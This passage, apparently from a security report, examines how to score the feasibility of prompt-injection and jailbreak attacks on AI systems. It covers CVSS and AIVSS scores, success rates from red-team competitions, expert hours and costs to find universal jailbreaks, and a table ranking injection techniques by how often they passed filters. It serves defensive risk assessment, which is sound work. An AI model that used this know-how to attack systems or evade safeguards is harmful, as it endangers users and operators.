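| EchoLeak | Microsoft | Network | Low | None | None | Changed | High, low, none | 3.89, High | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak | NVD | Network | Low | None | None | Unchanged | High, none, none | 3.89, High | 7.5 |
| CurXecute | GitHub | Network | High | Low | None | Changed | High, high, high | 1.78, Low | 8.5 |
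| CurXecute | NVD | Network | Low | None | None | Unchanged | High, high, high | 3.89, High | 9.8 |
| EmailGPT | Synopsys | Adjacent | Low | None | None | Unchanged | High, none, none | 2.84, Medium | 6.5 |
| EmailGPT | NVD | Network | Low | None | None | Unchanged | High, none, high | 3.89, High | 9.1 |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Microsoft | Network | High | None | Required | Unchanged | High, none, none | 1.62, Low | 5.3 |

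The damage column rates confidentiality, integrity and availability, in that order. The level next to each exploitability score comes from the vehicle standard's bands. The CVSS v3.1 vectors come from a public database that collects them, in its entries for EchoLeak (GCVE (2025)), CurXecute (GCVE (2025)), EmailGPT (GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-5184* (2024)) and the March 2026 flaw (GCVE (2026)). GitHub's own record gives CurXecute a base score of 8.6, but its vector works out at 8.5.

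NVD gave all three flaws it scored the maximum exploitability of 3.89, so its ratings don't distinguish between them. The organisations that issued the CVE numbers gave the four flaws exploitability scores from 1.62 to 3.89, which cover three of the vehicle standard's four levels. Whether a plain-language attack gets the top rating therefore depends partly on who scores it.

### Why the vendors and NVD disagree

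For CurXecute, GitHub and NVD disagree about the scope and about two of the four exploitability metrics, complexity and privileges. GitHub's rating of high complexity alone would lower the exploitability sub-score from 3.89 to 2.22. Its rating of low privileges alone would lower it only to 3.11, because requiring low privileges reduces the sub-score less under the changed scope that GitHub chose. Together, the two ratings lower it to 1.78.

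Neither GitHub nor NVD explains its choices in its record, but the description suggests possible reasons. The attack works only if the settings file is missing, which GitHub may have seen as a special condition. Posting in a company's Slack requires an account there, which could explain why GitHub rated the required privileges as low. An analyst could instead reach NVD's vector by reasoning that many projects lack the file and that the attacker needs no account in Cursor itself. NVD bases its vectors on publicly available information, while GitHub may have known more about the flaw.

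CVSS 4.0 could settle part of this disagreement. It has a separate metric, attack requirements, for conditions in the target that the attacker doesn't control, and it reserves complexity for defences the attacker must get around. The missing file would count as an attack requirement. But CVSS 4.0 doesn't calculate an exploitability sub-score, so an engineer could not use the result directly in the vehicle standard's CVSS-based method.

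The EmailGPT scores differ because Synopsys, the security company that reported the flaw, chose an adjacent attack vector, which means the attacker must be nearby or on the same local network. NVD chose network access, which fits an online service better. If using the service requires an account, combining network access with low required privileges would also give 2.84, so Synopsys's score could be correct even if its choice of attack vector is wrong.

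Synopsys also published a version 4.0 vector for EmailGPT that does rate the required privileges as low. It also records serious damage to other systems, whereas the company's version 3.1 vector has an unchanged scope, so the two vectors describe the same attack in incompatible ways.

Microsoft published its vector for EchoLeak on 11 June 2025 and NVD followed on 10 July, according to the change history in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). They agree on all four exploitability metrics, but their base scores differ by 1.8 points because Microsoft counted some damage to integrity and a leak that spreads beyond Copilot, while NVD counted only the loss of confidentiality.

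These choices change the order in which a company might fix the flaws. The organisations that issued the CVE numbers scored EchoLeak highest (9.3), followed by CurXecute (8.5) and EmailGPT (6.5). NVD scored CurXecute highest (9.8), followed by EmailGPT (9.1) and EchoLeak (7.5). NVD rated all three equally easy to exploit, so its order depends only on impact.

Both organisations rated user interaction in EchoLeak as "none", which is also open to question. Stappen and colleagues describe the attack as having a trigger path. If an engineer counted an employee's ordinary question to Copilot as user interaction, the exploitability score would fall to 2.84 and Microsoft's base score to 8.2.

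### Microsoft's other Copilot scores

Microsoft did mark user interaction as required in three Copilot records from 2026. One of them, CVE-2026-24299, also has high attack complexity, so its exploitability sub-score is only 1.62. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-41090* (2026) lists a May flaw with low attack complexity and a sub-score of 2.84. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) lists an August flaw with the same sub-score. Counting EchoLeak, Microsoft has given four Copilot flaws three different exploitability sub-scores.

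An outsider can't check whether these differences are justified. The descriptions of EchoLeak and CVE-2026-24299 both state that an unauthorised attacker could disclose information over a network, without explaining what the attacker has to do. An analyst who had only the description of CVE-2026-24299 would have no reason to choose high complexity.

Flaws that differ in feasibility can also have the same base score. The May flaw requires a user to do something first and EchoLeak does not, but both score 9.3 because the May flaw's damage to integrity is rated high instead of low.

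Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw in August 2026. Researchers at Varonis found that a crafted web address could make the assistant run instructions and send out data. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records that Copilot revealed the flaw when questioned. The attack-potential method adds points for inside knowledge, but that knowledge should score close to 0 if anyone can get it by asking the assistant.

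CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, measures ease more simply, by recording whether attackers could automate an attack. Its answer is yes for EchoLeak and no for CurXecute and CVE-2026-24299. MITRE's *Prompt Injection in EmailGPT* (2024) shows that the answer is also no for EmailGPT, so this measure separates EmailGPT from EchoLeak, although NVD rated the two as equally easy. The answer for EmailGPT is surprising because a short program could presumably send the same prompt as often as the service allows.

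The records also include EPSS, an estimate of the chance that someone will observe attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In autumn 2026 it was 7.2% for EchoLeak, 1.8% for CurXecute and 0.6% for CVE-2026-24299. This order matches the sub-scores from Microsoft and GitHub, but EPSS estimates attack activity rather than the effort an attack takes. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak well over a year earlier, so its EPSS figure is weak evidence of how easy the attack would be today.

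### Why SkillVetBench gives prompt injection a low score

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) found much lower CVSS scores for prompt injection in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people share so that others' agents can do new tasks. A malicious author can hide instructions in a skill that make the agent act against its user. The 19 prompt-injection skills in the test set had an average CVSS v4.0 score of 3.57, which is "low" severity.

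This 3.57 is a base score out of 10, so it is not comparable with EchoLeak's exploitability score of 3.89.

A language model read each skill's files and chose the CVSS metrics, and standard software then calculated the score. Nobody ran the skills during this evaluation, so the model could only infer what a hidden instruction might do, without observing a leak. Public records like EchoLeak's, by contrast, describe flaws that researchers have already exploited.

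The scoring system also lowers the average. Hossain and colleagues point out that CVSS has no metric for how easily text can hijack an agent. If the model rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, the CVSS score is 0, however easy the attack is. The average could be near 3.57 even if no skill scored close to that. For example, ten skills with a score of 0 and nine with 7.5 would average 3.55.

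Despite the low scores, the model flagged all 19 prompt-injection skills as suspicious or malicious. The scanner VirusTotal flagged none of them, and the scanner ClawScan flagged three.

The scores also depend on which model does the rating. On the project's public leaderboard, the average CVSS score was 3.35 when Llama-3.1-70B did the rating and 0.52 when Mixtral-8x7B did. The models rated different numbers of skills, so some of this gap may come from differences between the skills. One skill, which controls a Windows desktop, received a score of 10.0 and a label meaning that attackers were already exploiting it. The model could not have confirmed this exploitation from the files alone.

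Language models can also score severity too high. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models to score 240 vulnerability reports whose CVSS vectors a vendor and a researcher had agreed on. Every model overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports with every prompt tried. Such reports often describe the worst that could happen, and the models tended to treat possible damage as if it had occurred. A malicious skill's description is more likely to present it as useful, which may be why models score these skills too low.

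### How AIVSS adds agent factors

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to correct for what CVSS leaves out. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. It starts from a CVSS v4.0 base score and adds points for the capabilities of the agent:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

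Assessors score each of ten properties of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1 and add the scores. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial defences and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

EchoLeak has no published version 4.0 score to start from. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the score as pending, and OWASP tells assessors not to substitute a version 3.1 score. A version 4.0 vector that keeps NVD's ratings (network access, no obstacles, high damage to confidentiality only) gives 8.7. That score and the factor scores below are illustrative. The lower reading treats Copilot as a tool that answers questions about a user's files, and the higher one treats it as an agent that chooses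 its own tools.

| Factor | What it covers | Lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without human approval | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | Range and power of its tools | 0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Control by natural language | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Use of surrounding information in decisions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Different actions for the same input | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | Missing logs or untraceable reasoning | 0.5 | 1 |
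| Persistence | Memory within or across sessions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | Switching roles or permissions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Coordination with other agents | 0 | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own instructions, tools or code | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 3.0 | 7.5 |

Public demonstrations of EchoLeak exist, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. With the default mitigation factor of 1.00, the lower reading gives:

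8.7 + (10 − 8.7) × 0.30 × 0.97 = 9.1

The higher reading gives 9.6. Both are "critical", so a large disagreement about the agent changes the result by only half a point.

The mitigation factor has a larger effect. EchoLeak got past an existing content security policy, so an assessor could reasonably call Copilot's defences partial. The scores would then be 7.5 and 8.0, both "high". Partial defences limit any flaw's score to 8.3, which is below "critical", and strong defences limit it to 6.7, which is "medium". These steps resemble the all-or-nothing effect of guardrails on complexity in the clinical trees, although AIVSS has three steps instead of two. OWASP calls the value for strong defences provisional until organisations report data on how well their defences work.

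### Why AIVSS scores cluster near the top

The formula is easier to understand in another form. If k is the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier, then before mitigation:

AIVSS = (1 − k) × CVSS + k × 10

The result is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. The more capable the agent, the closer the scores for all its flaws are to 10, and the less the differences between those flaws affect the scores.

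If an engineer counts the employee's question in EchoLeak as passive user interaction, the CVSS v4.0 score falls from 8.7 to 7.1. Under the higher reading, the AIVSS score falls only from 9.6 to 9.2, which is still critical.

OWASP's ten worked examples show the same compression. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical and three high. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within the same severity band as equal, so the seven critical risks tie.

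For example, a gradual prompt injection that makes an online assistant give inaccurate answers has a CVSS score of 2.1, a factor sum of 6.5 and an AIVSS score of 7.1. On the same agent, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would still have an AIVSS score of 6.3. OWASP sees a large increase from the CVSS score to the AIVSS score as a sign that the company should restrict the agent instead of patching the flaw. This is useful advice about the agent, but the score gives little information about this particular attack.

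The same example also appears to contain an error. OWASP selects active user interaction because the attacker has to converse with the assistant, but in CVSS this metric concerns people other than the attacker. With no user interaction, the CVSS score would rise from 2.1 to 6.3, while the AIVSS score would rise only from 7.1 to 8.6 and stay "high".

Compression can hide mistakes like this one, which makes the final levels more stable. It hides real differences in feasibility in the same way.

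### Ease of attack or consequence?

Most AIVSS factors describe the consequences of a successful attack. Powerful tools, changing identities, connections to other agents and self-modification all increase what an attacker can do after an injection succeeds. OWASP describes the full set of factors as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws.

A few factors affect how easy the attack is. The attacker doesn't need to write code if plain language controls the agent's tools, and has one less obstacle if no human approves the agent's actions. But that autonomy also increases the harm, and long-term memory gives the attacker more sessions to work with while making the effects last longer. Since all ten factors go into one sum, an engineer can't recover a feasibility rating from it.

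AIVSS always treats non-determinism, an agent's tendency to respond differently to the same input, as a reason to raise the score. Yet this variation can make each attack attempt less likely to succeed, since the agent may resist nine times out of ten. OWASP writes that assessing agents requires a shift towards probability, but the AIVSS formula does not include an attack success rate.

The threat multiplier is closer to feasibility because a published demonstration spares later attackers much of the work. OWASP sets the default multiplier at 0.97, partly because prompt injections need no compiling and attackers can copy them quickly. That reasoning is sound for copied attacks, but it also means most plain-language attacks will get almost the same multiplier.

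Hossain and colleagues propose a different score for skills, the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS). It rates five properties from 0 to 3:

SARS = (2 × instruction risk + 1.5 × data sensitivity + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × reach + 2 × chaining) ÷ 2.7

Instruction risk measures ease of attack, because it covers how directly a user's text controls the skill. Data sensitivity, irreversibility and reach measure consequences. Chaining mostly does too, because it covers the extra harm possible when an agent combines skills. Ease of attack therefore contributes at most 2.2 of the 10 points.

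The average ratings for prompt-injection skills give a SARS score of 5.7 ("medium"), compared with 3.57 under CVSS. But the ease component hardly distinguishes between kinds of attack. Across all seven categories of malicious skill, average instruction risk ranges only from 2.00 to 2.19, and average reach from 1.00 to 2.00. SARS mainly ranks skills by the damage they could do, which CVSS underestimates when the harm is in the instructions.

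### Scores for jailbreaks

0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for generative AI, designed its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework for attacks that have no CVE number and may not leak anything. The framework rates a jailbreak technique by how many models and vendors it affects, how many forbidden subjects it works on, and how fully the answers provide what the attacker asked for.

The first two measure how widely a technique works, and the third measures what the attacker gets. None measures the effort needed to find or use the technique. A jailbreak that took an expert a month to develop would score the same as one a teenager found in an afternoon, as long as both worked equally well on the same models and subjects.

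Wide reach makes later attacks easier, because someone who copies the technique can use it on many products without changing it. But for an engineer with one product, reach matters less than whether the jailbreak works on that product. A technique that works on a dozen other models but not on the dealer's chatbot could score high and still be useless against the dealer.

### Do different raters agree?

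A score can distinguish between attacks only if different people would assign it in roughly the same way. In the public records, EchoLeak, CurXecute and EmailGPT each have two CVSS 3.1 vectors, with four exploitability metrics per vector. The raters agree on nine of the 12 metrics but reach the same exploitability score for only one of the three flaws. A difference in one metric moved EmailGPT from "medium" to "high".

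Three flaws are too few to estimate how often raters disagree, and they are well-known cases rather than a random sample. Feng and colleagues found similar disagreement between two published sets of CVSS ratings, which differed on three of the four reports the team examined most closely. On those three reports, even a perfect model could match only one of the two official ratings.

The disagreement is larger among language models. Hossain and colleagues had four models rate the same set of skills. The models flagged between 35% and 95% of the skills as vulnerable, and their average SARS scores ranged from 1.74 to 5.57. The model with the highest average flagged only 43% of the skills. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining several models' ratings, which would reduce the influence of any one model but would not correct an error that all the models share.

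OWASP gives one set of factor scores for each worked example, so the examples can't show whether two assessors would agree. Assessors are more likely to agree on a single factor with the three-step scale than with a finer one, but they can still interpret the definitions differently, as the two readings of Copilot show. Counting the models on which a jailbreak works requires less judgement, if both raters test the same versions with the same prompts. Judging how fully an answer complies is harder to standardise.

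## Measuring the attempts and hours an attack takes

Most of the scores so far came from people or models judging an attack's difficulty, often from a short description, and these judges frequently disagreed. Evaluators can instead attack the system and record the share of attempts that succeed, the hours an expert works, or the money an attacker would have to spend. These measurements could distinguish between plain-language attacks that all score close to 0 on the attack-potential table.

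### From a success rate to a number of tries

If every try succeeds with the same probability p, and no try affects another, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

P(success within k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one try fails, and (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k tries fail. An injection that works 10% of the time has a 27% chance of succeeding within three tries (1 − 0.9³) and a 52% chance within seven.

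| Success rate per try | Tries for an even chance | Tries for a 90% chance | Time for an even chance, at a minute per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 7 minutes |
| 0.5% | 139 | 460 | 2 hours 19 minutes |

The second attack is 20 times less reliable, but both take under a day, so the vehicle standard gives each 0 points for elapsed time. An attacker who tries once a minute around the clock would need more than a day only if the success rate were below about 1 in 2,000. Time alone would move the attack out of the "high" band only if the search lasted more than a month, which means a success rate below about 1 in 60,000. Putting measured times into the existing table therefore changes very little. An engineer who wants the rating to reflect the difference between 10% and 0.5% has to report the success rate itself.

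### What the competitions counted

The largest collections of attempts come from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, which pays people to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April of that year. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The reported success rate was 5.7% for direct injections, 27.1% for indirect ones and 12.7% overall.

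Those percentages are shares of user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts. Dividing the successes by the attempts gives a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. An engineer who put 12.7% into the formula would conclude that an attacker needs six tries for an even chance of success, while 3.4% gives about 20.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with only indirect attacks. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a program. To succeed, the attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give a final answer that didn't reveal the attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5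 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, an attacker would need 139 tries for an even chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5 and eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The later competition counted attempts instead of sessions and added the requirement to hide the attack, so the fall from 27.1% to 3.2% doesn't mean that agents became eight times harder to attack. Participants could also read the whole conversation beforehand and see how the agent responded, which a real attacker usually couldn't do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

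### Why the formula overestimates persistence

Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula gives an 80% chance of at least one success in each scenario, so participants should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. The uneven spread of attempts is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some scenarios were probably much harder than the 0.5% average implies.

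Anthropic's own measurements of its model Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026 and reported by VentureBeat, show the same pattern. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% at the eighth attempt and be practically 100% long before the 200th. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without the additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

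A mix of easy and impossible targets can produce this result. Suppose an injection works 20% of the time against half of all targets and never against the other half. The average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts a 65% chance of success within ten tries. The actual chance is 45%, and it can never exceed 50%, no matter how many times the attacker tries.

For *Systematically Analysing Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in Diverse LLM Architectures*, Heverin, Benjamin and colleagues tried the same four prompts on 36 small models in October 2024. Each prompt worked on between 53% and 61% of the models. If the results had been independent, all four prompts would have worked on about 10% of the models, and none would have worked on 4%. The actual shares were 28% and 14%, so a model that resists one prompt is more likely to resist another.

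The number of attempts an attack takes also depends on the attacker's aim. In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined 37 tasks that an application might perform, 21 ways of delivering an injection and 185 things an attacker might want. On Llama 3, harmless aims succeeded 48.4% of the time, while aims that broke the model's usage policy succeeded 13.3% of the time. A formula based on the 13.3% average would predict about an even chance of success within five tries, even for the roughly one third of prohibited aims that never succeeded in any combination.

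The formula works better when each try is a different attack that has worked before. The organisers of the 2025 competition took 4,700 of its successful attacks and tested them on 19 models. One query broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. If one query breaks 20%, the formula predicts that ten will break 89%, and the actual figure for most models was close to 100%. Most agents had failed in nearly every scenario after 10 to 100 queries.

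A product team can avoid much of this problem by measuring how often attacks succeed within 1, 10 and 100 tries, separately for each outcome it wants to prevent. Extrapolating from a single average rate can greatly overstate a persistent attacker's chance of success, and it hides which outcomes are easy to achieve.

### When a low success rate protects the system

The difference between a 10% and a 0.5% success rate matters most when the attacker has few attempts. With only one chance, such as a single message that an assistant will read before a meeting, the attack with the 10% rate is 20 times as likely to work. If a service locks an account after five failures, the attacker succeeds within those five tries 41% of the time at the higher rate and 2.5% of the time at the lower one. A lockout is much less effective on a public chatbot with no login, because the attacker can open a new session.

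Monitoring has a similar effect. Suppose the operator notices each failed try with probability d and then blocks the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is:

P(success before detection) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

If the operator notices one in 20 failed attempts, an attack with a 10% success rate has a 69% chance of succeeding before it is noticed, while one with a 0.5% success rate has only a 9% chance. Neither attack-potential points nor CVSS exploitability would reflect that difference.

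In an indirect attack, the attacker often has to wait for the victim to act. The planted message in the earlier car example scored 4 points, not counting points for the few days spent on its wording. Suppose the driver asks to hear messages once a day, and each new message is one try. At a 10% success rate, the attacker needs a week on top of the preparation for an even chance of success. Elapsed time then scores 4 points and the total is 8, so the feasibility is still "high". At a 0.5% success rate, the attacker needs about four and a half months, which scores 17 points and brings the total to 21, so the feasibility is "low".

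This holds only for an attacker who wants one particular driver. An attacker who would accept any driver can send the message to 139 people on the same day and avoid the wait. A TARA should therefore state whether the attack is aimed at one victim or many before applying a success rate.

An attacker can also lose the channel when an attempt fails. A victim who notices odd text in a calendar entry may delete it and block the sender, and someone may take down a suspicious sign after the first car ignores it. An attacker who types another sentence into a chatbot runs no comparable risk.

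### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, records how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many malicious requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Obtaining help with biological misuse took an expert ten minutes on the first system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the second.

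The attack-potential table gives both tests 0 points for elapsed time. They might differ slightly on expertise, because the ten-minute attack used a publicly known vulnerability that a layman could perhaps have copied (0 points), while the seven-hour attack required an expert to develop a new jailbreak (6 points). Both totals are well within the "high" band. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop something similar. If a novice did it in a month, the table would give 4 points for elapsed time and 0 for expertise, and would therefore rate the attack as less effort than the expert's, which scored 0 and 6.

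The factor of 40 is still hard to interpret because it reflects both the second system's stronger safeguards and a known weakness in the first that the expert could exploit. AISI also compared only two systems, and only on biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. It found that the same model could be much quicker to jailbreak for requests outside biology, and that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. An hours figure therefore applies to one model, one kind of request and one type of access. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so the hours measure how much a safeguard delays an expert and are no evidence that it would stop one.

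### Dollars, and the value of skill

The non-profit FAR.AI measures effort in money. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They tested four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

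| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The expert-guided column measures how much expertise reduces the number of attempts, which the attack-potential table leaves to judgement. A random combination had a 1.8% chance of being a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an attacker would have to test 39 for an even chance of finding one. With expert guidance the chance was 46%, and two were enough. For Grok 4.5, expert guidance reduced the number from 11 to one. An attacker without expertise could make up for the difference by spending a few hundred dollars or less, but the standard's table has no way to trade money for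 expertise.

The estimates assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with these tools and are not market prices. The figures don't include the cost of building the tools. For the two models that never failed, $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, because zero successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

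The unit of effort can change which system looks secure. OpenAI reports that it used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. But according to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's documentation states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks AISI reported, which may be one reason FAR.AI found none afterwards. Hours of skilled human work and hours of automated search are not directly comparable, so a measured rating has to specify who or what did the searching.

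### Differences between kinds of injection

An engineer could rate a new attack by its kind, without testing it, if some kinds of injection succeed more often than others. For *AttackEval*, Wang (2026) wrote 25 prompts for each of ten kinds and ran them against a simulated email assistant with progressively stronger filters. The results below are for the simplest filter, which blocks suspicious keywords, and the strongest, which also tries to detect the sender's intent.

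| Kind of injection | Passed the keyword filter | Passed the strongest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded or disguised text | 84% | 76% |
| Instruction split over several messages | 64% | 52% |
| Flattery or promised rewards | 64% | 48% |
| Emotional appeals | 56% | 44% |
| False signal that the task is complete | 52% | 32% |
| Threats | 48% | 32% |
| Fictional framing | 64% | 28% |
| Open order to ignore the rules | 36% | 24% |
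| Instruction placed in structured data | 24% | 16% |
| Assigned persona | 68% | 12% |

An attacker could prepare any of these in a day with a laptop and public knowledge, so they would receive nearly the same score on the attack-potential table. Their results against the filters, however, differ by a factor of six. The order also changes with the filter, so a ranking by kind is valid only for a particular defence. Assigning the model a persona was the second most successful method against keyword filtering and the least successful against the strongest filter.

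The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. The test used no language model, and Wang counted a prompt as successful if it passed the filter, whether or not a real assistant would have obeyed it. With 25 prompts of each kind, 12% means three prompts, and the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The strongest filter also let through more disguised prompts than the previous one (76% against 72%), which is odd because it is supposed to add checks to that filter.

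Wang also gives a rate of 97.6% for disguised text combined with an emotional appeal, but calculated it instead of measuring it. The calculation treats the two methods as independent tries, which gives 1 − (0.24 × 0.56), or 87%, and then adds 11 percentage points because the methods supposedly complement each other.

Tests on real models produce a different order. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran automated jailbreaks for 7,826 harmful requests against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fixed templates that disguised the request, including encodings and role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the successes came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the request after each refusal, and those successes usually took one or two revisions.

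Simple attacks sometimes succeed more often than elaborate ones. Cui and colleagues found that simple injections succeeded 39.7% of the time on Llama 3 and complex ones 24.6%, perhaps because developers had already trained the model to resist well-known elaborate methods. An engineer would be right to give the complex attack more points for expertise because it takes more effort, even though it succeeded less often.

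### Attackers who adapt and models that change

A test with a fixed set of attacks measures how well a defence handles that set, but attackers can study the defence and adapt. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that published defences performed worse than their developers had reported when tested against attacks adapted to them and on a wider range of tasks. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) described the same pattern for many defences that had first seemed effective. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

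A low measured rate is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. Gemini, for instance, refused every repeat of the original window attack, a measured success rate of 0%, but Yair then achieved the same outcome another way. FAR.AI's figures have the same limitation, because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses.

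Rates also go out of date when developers release a new model. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. An update can also make some outcomes harder and others easier. Expert-guided combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on the newer model.

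An engineer can't estimate the new rate from the new model's capability. AISI found almost no correlation between capability and resistance to attack, and the correlation in Dziemian and colleagues' data was weak and not statistically significant. Someone has to run the test again, and the test may have changed. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark, so readers can't compare some of the results with older ones. For a car that stays on the road for 15 years, a measured rate would need a date, a model version and a plan for repeating the measurement.

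### Finding an attack and reusing it

The competitions mostly measured how hard it is to find an attack, and copying one is much easier. On Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt in 200 succeeded during the competition. At that rate, an attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of finding an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already broken models in the Claude and GPT families, at least half worked again on the same model, so someone who already has the text of a successful attack would need about one attempt for the same chance.

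Attacks that broke well-defended models were also the most reusable. Those that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A few people who find reusable attacks can therefore reduce the effort everyone else needs. In the same competition, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In the 2025 competition, an attacker only had to insert the harmful request into a single template to break 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

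Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because developers block the ones that circulate widely. The underlying method often still works, so later attackers only need to reword the attack, which takes some skill but much less than inventing it. AISI's expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a known vulnerability, which may be a fair estimate of how long this rewording takes an expert.

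Measuring both the effort to find a working attack and the success rate of the best public attacks against the current version would describe the situation better than either measurement alone. The vehicle standard suggests using the easiest path, so the second measurement determines the rating as soon as a working text is public. An engineer who had recorded 139 tries for an attack would have to change that figure to one try on the day the text appeared, and measure again once the developer had blocked it.

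## Assuming the attack succeeds and rating what follows

Measured success rates go out of date when a developer updates a model or someone publishes a prompt that works. Engineers can avoid depending on them by giving every plain-language attack the top feasibility level. They then assume the attacker controls the model and rank systems by what the model could do next. An assistant that can read and forward a person's email ranks as a greater risk than the car dealer's chatbot, although the chatbot is slightly easier to attack.

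The idea comes from advice on designing AI agents. That advice barely covers feasibility levels, but an engineer who follows it has no strong reason to rate an attack's feasibility below the top level in a risk matrix.

### Why the NCSC plans for a hijacked model

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Programmers can normally repair such a program, but he argues that language models are "inherently confusable". If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after a team has added defences, he argues, it may not be a good use for a language model.

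He considers the impact of an injection to be the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He therefore puts more weight on restricting the system's actions with ordinary software than on trying to keep malicious text away from the model. For example, a model without an email tool can't send email even if it reads an instruction to do so.

He also recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can send a user an email but can't search the user's inbox, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to search the inbox either.

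### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that developers can apply to a design. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state, for example by deleting a file, or communicate with the outside world.

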